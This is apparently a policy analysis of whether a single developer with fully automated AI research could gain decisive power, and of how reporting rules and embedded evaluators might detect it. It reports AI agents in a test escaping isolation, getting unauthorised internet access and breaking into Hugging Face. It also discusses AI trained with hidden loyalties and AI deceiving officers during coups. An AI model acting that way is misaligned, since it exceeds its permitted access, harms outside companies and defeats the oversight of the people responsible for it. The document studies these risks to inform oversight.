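Cyberattack is probably the fastest route because it needs little new equipment. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading project could sabotage rivals' training runs or tamper with their models so that they secretly served the leader. This would extend the leader's lead in calendar time, which acceleration alone doesn't do. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace.

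In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents a set of cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that AI can attack a real company without human direction. It also weakens the assumption that a company leading in AI research could direct its systems reliably enough to dominate anyone, because OpenAI had not wanted the attack.

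Breaking into a company is also far easier than disabling a major power. Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that might give a state a decisive advantage, and these differ greatly in how much someone would have to build:

- A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure would be mostly software.
- Finding every hidden missile launcher might need little new hardware if existing satellites collected enough data.
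- Tracking submarines throughout the oceans would probably need many new sensors.
- Stopping a nuclear attack would need interceptors, which take time to manufacture and test.

The first could plausibly arrive within four months, but it would leave the enemy's nuclear weapons in place. Removing that threat requires near perfection. A defence that stopped 99% of 200 warheads would still let two through. A leader might also hesitate to trust a system it could never fully test.

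Davidson and colleagues argue that one AI project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. They estimate that, by 2030, a leading project could run the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers, if AI used computation as efficiently as the brain. If 2 million people, a tenth of the world's researchers, work in military research, the project would match a decade of their work in four years at the low end and in less than four hours at the high end. Davidson and colleagues favour the high end, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. In either case, the project would still need to test and build its designs.

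### Economic growth

About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, is spent on human labour. A company whose AI could do most of that work might eventually earn much of that money. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend increasingly on advanced chips, because chips would supply labour as well as computation.

Davidson and colleagues mention the possibility of a company outgrowing its own state and legally buying control of most of the country's resources, though they don't say how plausible they find it. Suppose a company produces $100 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, and the rest of that economy grows by 3% a year. If the company doubled its output every year, it would produce as much as the rest of the economy after about eight and a half years. If it doubled its output every three months, it would take about two years. Both periods are much longer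 than four months, and people would notice the company's growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a company could also try to protect a temporary advantage by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using its influence to shape regulation. But patents protect a company only if courts enforce them, so relying on them makes the company more dependent on a government.

Governments might respond slowly. Davidson and colleagues note that competition lawsuits often take years, and that American law allows a monopoly if the company hasn't behaved anti-competitively. A government could use emergency powers instead, but only if it recognised in time that the company was a threat.

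A state has a better chance than a company of turning growth into dominance because it starts with a whole economy and can raise taxes. RAND's model suggests that it could do so even without sole possession of automated research. It would still need physical capacity, and trade would spread some of the gains to its rivals. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI companies would have "vast incentives" to trade, because they know much less than others about every field except AI.

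### Seizing a state

A small group could avoid competing with the whole world by taking over a state that already has an army. Traditional coups need willing soldiers and officials. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need, even in established democracies, if leaders replaced those people with systems that obeyed only the leaders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a related argument about police and armies, whose ability to refuse orders or turn against a government gives the public some protection.

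A company executive would need a less direct method, since nobody expects an army to take orders from a technology company. The executive might have the company's AI build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, which would pass them on to later generations until the military bought a system that had them. Training AI to deceive people in this way currently takes a lot of technical work, and others can easily discover the result. Full automation of AI research could make such training easier, because no human researcher would need to take part.

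A coup could succeed with a small force. Davidson and colleagues mention that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene, so they may be a poor guide to countries where soldiers would defend the constitution. AI might prevent intervention by disabling equipment or by convincing officers that the coup had already succeeded.

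A research lead isn't enough by itself for any of the military routes in the report. Most of them require armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. The exception is a secret build-up of new weapons, which would need factories and materials.

A head of state could instead use AI to gain power gradually. In one of the report's scenarios, a leader with exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at political strategy wins landslide elections, monitors opponents, and stages a cyberattack to justify emergency powers. This route needs no robot soldiers, but it depends on AI becoming far more persuasive than human campaigners, and on courts and voters failing to respond. This route is also much easier for someone who already holds office.

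*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who use unrestricted access to their company's newest system to gain power. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists routes for developers, military leaders and politicians. These accounts are not fully independent. 80,000 Hours says its article is largely based on the coups report, and Davidson is also one of Chan's co-authors.

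Scenarios can also make an outcome seem likelier than it is. In one example from the coups report, the head of a national AI project replaces his researchers with AI, adds secret loyalties that no outsider can detect, sells the results to the military, and surrounds the White House with robots. Like the threshold claim, the scenario requires every step to hold, so five such steps with a 50% chance each would give it about a 3% chance. Other routes to a coup would add to the total risk, but nobody knows by how much.

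### Concentrated influence without a speed-up

Automation could concentrate power inside a company even if research hardly got any faster. Today, a company's leaders need hundreds of skilled people, who can object, resign or tell a journalist what is happening. If AI did their work, a few executives could run the company with little scrutiny. This could happen without bad intentions, since replacing expensive staff might be profitable.

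The effect on secrecy could be large. Suppose each person who knew about a dangerous plan had an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reported it would be about 87% if 100 people knew, but only about 10% if five did.

Automation might temporarily have the opposite effect and increase hiring, because it makes each remaining employee more productive. A company could also use cheap AI labour to audit its own decisions, or hire more people to oversee the work. That would depend partly on its leaders, who might prefer less oversight.

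This problem can arise without a lead over rivals, since three equally advanced companies could each end up under the control of a few people. But sole possession would make it worse. Davidson and colleagues note that no outsider would have the technical ability to check the leader's systems for hidden loyalties, and that the government and military might depend on a single supplier.

### Obstacles that block dominance and obstacles that delay it

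Several obstacles could stop a leader or merely slow it down. The judgements in the table assume that the leader controls its own AI.

| Obstacle | If the leader is a company | If the leader is a state |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and factories take time | Delays dominance | Delays it, probably for less time |
| The leader depends on chips and power | Blocks it if the government acts in time | Delays it |
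| A government can seize the project | Blocks the company, but may give the state its lead | Doesn't apply |
| Rivals sabotage the project | Delays it, or blocks it if the follower overtakes | The same, with a greater risk of war |
| Defence improves as well as attack | May block it if others have the same tools | May block it, especially against nuclear powers |

Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists still have to run experiments, companies have to build supply chains for specialised materials, and both have to comply with regulation. These delays help followers. If software advances at nine times the recent pace, a four-month lead is equivalent to three years of progress at the recent pace, but it gives the leader only a four-month head start on construction. If new weapons took two years to build, a follower that began four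 months after the leader could finish four months after it. A state could shorten the process by waiving regulations or taking over factories, which a company can't do.

A company's data centres are large and need a great deal of electricity, and its government can cut off the supply or send in the police. One company researcher in Field's interviews thought the FBI would raid a company that tried to keep such AI to itself. Automation would make a seizure easier, because the government wouldn't need many employees to cooperate to keep the project running. The main danger might then be that the head of state gained control of the leading company's systems. Seizure therefore protects better against dominance by a company than against dominance in general.

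No higher authority can seize a state's project, but other countries can stop selling the state equipment. Taiwan, for example, is central to the production of AI chips. An embargo might still have little effect during a software explosion lasting a few months, because the state could keep running the chips it already had.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before a leader can dominate them. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence. If a state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert attacks on its training runs and escalating if necessary to strikes on its data centres. Each state would know this and so hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the main AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

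Sabotage alone wouldn't necessarily stop a leader for good, because the leader could restore its models from copies kept elsewhere and its researchers would still know their methods. But a six-month setback would put a follower four months behind into the lead, unless the leader retaliated. If it did, the two states might keep slowing each other down.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the objection that sabotage may get harder. A well-funded project could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses, and better surveillance could make covert operations more difficult. Rivals might then have only missile strikes left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. They might also feel pressure to attack before the defences improved.

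In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered this kind of attack to cripple China's nuclear programme, but it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Fear of a rival's breakthrough therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. Yet the fear could start a war even if the threshold claim were false, because a government would act on what it believed its rival was about to gain.

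Better defences are most likely to help in digital fields, where Chan and colleagues think protection could keep pace with attack. The same AI that finds a weakness can help fix it. But if only the leader has the best AI, the leader can strengthen its own networks while its rivals' remain vulnerable. Rivals would have to rely on older systems or on help from someone with access to the best AI, and their organisations might take weeks to install a fix that AI wrote in minutes.

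Nuclear weapons protect a state even if its rival has better AI, as long as enough of the weapons would survive a first strike. A rival company has no such deterrent and would depend on its government for protection. Sole possession could therefore let one company ruin another long before it let one major power subdue another.

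## How sole possession could be detected

Governments and rivals can respond to sole possession only if they learn in time that one developer has fully automated its research and that no other developer has. So far, outsiders have no regular source of information about either. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of a new model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

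### Why outsiders might miss it

A company uses its newest system internally before selling it, if it sells it at all. Once a system is on sale, customers report problems, researchers test it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a purely internal system produces none of these signals. Companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards and more access, such as permission to launch training runs, so testing the product may reveal little about the system that does the research. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests shortly before release couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

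It would also be hard to tell when a company had fully automated its research. No company is likely to remove all its human researchers just to see whether the work slows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that automating the last human task, such as setting the direction of research, could speed up progress enormously yet barely change AI's measured share of the work.

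Even perfect data from one company couldn't establish sole possession, because that depends on what the others have. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, for each of four rivals, that it lacks full automation. If the four judgements are independent, the assessor is only about 66% sure that none of them has it. A rival could also steal the leader's system without anyone noticing. Sarma and colleagues warn that internal research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, which makes them a valuable target.

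### What a company could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures, most of which need internal data. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring reports on matters such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of efficiency gains, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and automated researchers.

AI's share of contributions is the most direct measure of automation, but it depends on what counts as a contribution. People and AI often write different parts of the same program or analysis, so a company would have to track who produced what. The software company Cursor has proposed a standard for labelling AI-generated code, but ideas are harder to label. A high share also doesn't show that people have become unnecessary, because one good idea from a researcher might matter more than thousands of lines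 of code.

A company could test whether it has fully automated AI research by giving the same tasks to AI alone and to people working with AI. If the mixed teams did better, people would still be contributing something. If AI alone did just as well on every kind of task, that would be strong evidence of full automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider such experiments moderately feasible, but the experiments need skilled researchers as participants, and the results depend on who takes part and which tasks are chosen. Ambiguous, long projects favour mixed teams, and a week-long experiment couldn't show whether AI would choose the right research programme for a year.

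Other measures track the jobs that AI may take over last. After each major decision, such as launching a training run, a company could ask its staff whether AI proposed the options or only drafted the memo. It could also list what its AI systems may do without human approval. But staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and human approval can be a formality. Companies would probably share the survey results only in confidence, because the results would reveal strategy.

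A large and lasting rise in the pace of efficiency gains would be a sign of automated research, but it could have other causes. Some improvements save more compute at larger scales. In one comparison that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. A company that only bought more chips could therefore seem to have become better at research. Efficiency can also improve while the best results stay the same. For example, the compute needed to score 50% on a test might fall every year while the best score stayed at 75%.

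Evidence about the pace of progress also arrives late. Anthropic's models seem to have begun improving faster around October 2025, but METR did not publish its assessment until November 2026. Outsiders can make their own estimates from released models, but many companies stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024. OpenAI has since released some data on how well its successive models predict text, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

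Spending might reveal automation sooner, since automated researchers require spending on compute rather than salaries. One proposed measure is compute's share of all research spending. The invented figures below, in billions of dollars a year, show why that share isn't enough.

| Situation | Staff | Experiments and training | Running AI researchers | Compute's share | AI researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
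| Start | 1 | 3 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| More automated researchers | 1 | 3 | 6 | 90% | 60% |
| A bigger training run | 1 | 8 | 1 | 90% | 10% |

Compute's share rises to 90% in both cases, but the company has more automated researchers in only one of them. The last column can also be misleading. If better software halved the cost of running each AI researcher, the company could keep the same workforce for $3 billion instead of $6 billion, and compute's share would fall to 43%.

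Companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes, so reporting them would take little extra work. The main difficulty is confidentiality, because a detailed breakdown of compute would show competitors how much a company has and how productively it uses it. Companies might also misreport their automation, for instance by understating it to avoid government intervention, so an independent party would need to check the figures.

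### Signs visible from outside

Without internal data, outsiders would have to rely on side effects of automation. Each has other plausible causes.

| Sign | How automation could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute for customers | The company runs AI researchers instead | A chip shortage or a large training run |
| High power use | A large automated workforce needs many chips | Serving customers or training models |
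| Less hiring | AI does the work of new staff | Less funding or a change of strategy |
| Fewer publications | Secrecy becomes more valuable | Ordinary commercial secrecy |
| A sudden jump between releases | Research has sped up | A long wait or much more compute |

A shift of compute from customers to internal use may be the most informative sign of automated research, because automated researchers need compute to run. Comparing internal use with customer use also helps distinguish automation from the company's general growth. Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's compute from its spending, but they can't see how it is used. They would have to look for tighter usage limits, higher prices or slower service for customers.

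Power use has the same weakness, since a busy data centre needs a lot of electricity whatever work it does. It could still help show whether only one developer has full automation. A rival needs many chips to run a large automated workforce, and big data centres are hard to hide. An observer could use power data to list the developers that might have full automation, and then look at each more closely.

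Outsiders can follow a company's headcount through sites such as LinkedIn, but hiring might even rise shortly before full automation, while AI is making staff more productive. A company could also keep its researchers long after it stopped needing them.

A jump in capability between releases is hard to interpret without knowing when the company trained its models. The same jump could come from a year of ordinary research or a few weeks of much faster research. A leader that withheld its best models would produce no visible jump. Publications are just as ambiguous, because a company can publish impressive results without revealing how much of its AI research it has automated.

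Several weak signs together can still be useful. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has full automation, and each sign is three times as likely if it does. One sign raises the probability to about 14%. Three independent signs raise it to about 59%. But the signs may have a common cause. A company preparing a huge training run might restrict customers' use and delay its next release without having automated any more of its research.

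### Trigger levels in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability levels at which the companies take extra precautions, and some of these levels concern AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two more after a workshop with 20 participants, but describes them as communication tools, not triggers for action. The table gives OpenAI's level as of March 2026 and Anthropic's as of July 2026.

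| Source | Level |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, "High" | The effect equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | Doing without AI agents would cost a company more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers |
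| Clymer and colleagues, second threshold | AI can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of frontier training |

Google DeepMind's framework similarly recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. None of these levels refers to a lead over rivals, so a company would cross them at the same point whether or not it had equally advanced competitors.

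Some of the levels also come well before full automation. Suppose a company's output would fall by 50% without AI agents and by 40% without half its staff. It would have crossed the first of Clymer and colleagues' thresholds, but people would still be doing a lot of valuable work. Under full automation, laying off the entire research staff would not reduce output.

It can be hard to tell when a company has crossed a level like Anthropic's. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the level (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's later estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace doesn't settle the matter, because the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

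The week METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing companies make before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the level. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. If informed people can disagree about this after an 11-week investigation inside the company, outsiders would probably struggle to date full automation from public evidence.

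*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic hasn't proposed levels of the published automation metrics at which limits would apply. AI's measured share of the research could therefore keep rising without setting off Anthropic's trigger, as long as overall progress didn't speed up enough.

The precautions could help a leader stay ahead. Anthropic plans to make its AI much harder to steal by the time it reaches the level the company has set, and Clymer and colleagues want defences against very well-resourced attackers. Better security would reduce the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would also make it harder for a rival to end the leader's sole possession through theft.

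### What companies must report

California, New York and the European Union have rules that cover at least some internal use of AI. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. The table shows the main duties under the rules as of January 2026, based on Kwon and Casper's account.

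| Rules | Information about internal use | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Mainly a high-level safety framework, if the system stays internal | Reports throughout a model's life |

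Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their quarterly duties apply to large frontier developers, which must also publish frameworks explaining how they handle catastrophic risks from internal use. California's law protects employees with certain safety duties when they report concerns. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to register with the state.

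Kwon and Casper find three kinds of gap. First, it is unclear which internal systems the rules cover. California and New York require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The EU's rules apply to systems companies put into service for their own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think AI used to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for the exemption.

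Internal systems can also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it daily on new internal data and connecting it to more tools. By March its capabilities may be very different, even if the company judged each change too small to report. The EU's code requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material.

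Regulators also lack independent information. California and New York ask for summaries but not the underlying test data, and they cannot check the summaries. A federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied would let the government demand code, training data and the models themselves. But officials would first need to know which company to ask, and they might have no reason to suspect a company that used its system only internally.

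A company could therefore submit an accurate summary that described its risks as low without disclosing that AI now did all of its research. The regulator also could not tell from the summary whether only that company had automated its research, unless it collected comparable data from the company's rivals.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work. That fits automated research well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. Regulators could instead set a threshold for the total compute used to run an internal system. This would be easier to verify but might miss an efficient system or cover a harmless one.

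Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies' secrets, but they would also hide sole possession. If five equally large companies had automated 60% of their research on average, all five might be at 60%, or one might be at 100% and the others at 50%.

More detailed reports would give the government more power, which could help create the sole possession the reports are meant to detect. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured.

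### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators can find out much more if they work inside a company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks and company equipment, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. They can't see customer data or privileged conversations with lawyers, and they need special approval to see the design of the models.

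METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly if it thinks too much has been removed. These terms should make it hard for Anthropic to hide a major change in automation from the evaluators for long. The public might still see little of the evidence, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of acceleration. Evidence that would prove a lead may often be too sensitive to publish.

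OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow tasks and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

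OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreements, warned that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

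Both programmes are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. By Anthropic's account, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its agreements as fulfilling that pledge. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier promise. Anthropic's arrangement and OpenAI's show how differently companies can interpret the same pledge.

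Evaluators could notice full automation approaching before it appeared in any product. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that in November 2026, METR judged that AI working fully autonomously couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training. A change in that judgement would be an important warning.

Such a warning would still be about only one company. METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its team at Anthropic works under binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see that team's work. Comparing the two companies would probably require consent from both, and it would leave out Google and the Chinese developers.

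METR's existing data show why inside access to one company isn't enough to detect sole possession. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, but METR had data on unreleased models only from Anthropic, so the rivals might look slower partly because their best models are missing.

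A fair comparison would require the same tests and the same definition of automated work for every developer, and would date each model from the end of its training. Governments could make this comparison if they had staff inside each company, as American regulators already do at nuclear plants and large banks. But a government would have authority over only some of the world's developers.

### Thirty months in one report

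Accurate reports could still arrive too late. The table shows how much progress would happen during the reporting periods in current laws if research sped up, measured by how long the same progress would take at today's pace.

| Reporting period | At twice today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 years | 10 years |
| One quarter | 6 months | 30 months |
| 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
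| 72 hours | 6 days | 1 month |

At ten times today's pace, one quarterly report would cover progress that now takes 30 months. If software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months, that is nearly seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold improvement. In the earlier example, where the pace takes 18 months to reach tenfold, the report for the last quarter of that period would cover about 25 months of progress at today's rate.

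Checking the report would take more time. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks. A company progressing at ten times today's pace would make about another 25 months' worth of progress in that time.

Sole possession might end before anyone confirms it. Suppose a company fully automates its research just after sending in a quarterly summary, and a rival does the same four months later. The company's next summary arrives three months after the first. If officials need another month to check it, they confirm the leader's sole possession on the day it ends, after the leader has had four months to attack its rivals or secure its position.

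Faster reporting would help. A company could report after each doubling of software efficiency instead of each quarter. That would mean a report every four and a half months at today's pace, and about every two weeks at ten times that pace. Officials would need to read and act on reports that quickly, and the company would need to measure its efficiency continuously. Kwon and Casper also suggest continuous records of changes to internal systems, with automated monitoring to help people inspect them.

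Clymer and colleagues want companies to quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. Evaluators inside the companies could provide a second warning, ideally without waiting for the company to review a public report. Either warning would be useful only if the government had already decided how to respond. Chan and colleagues argue that preparations must be made in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.
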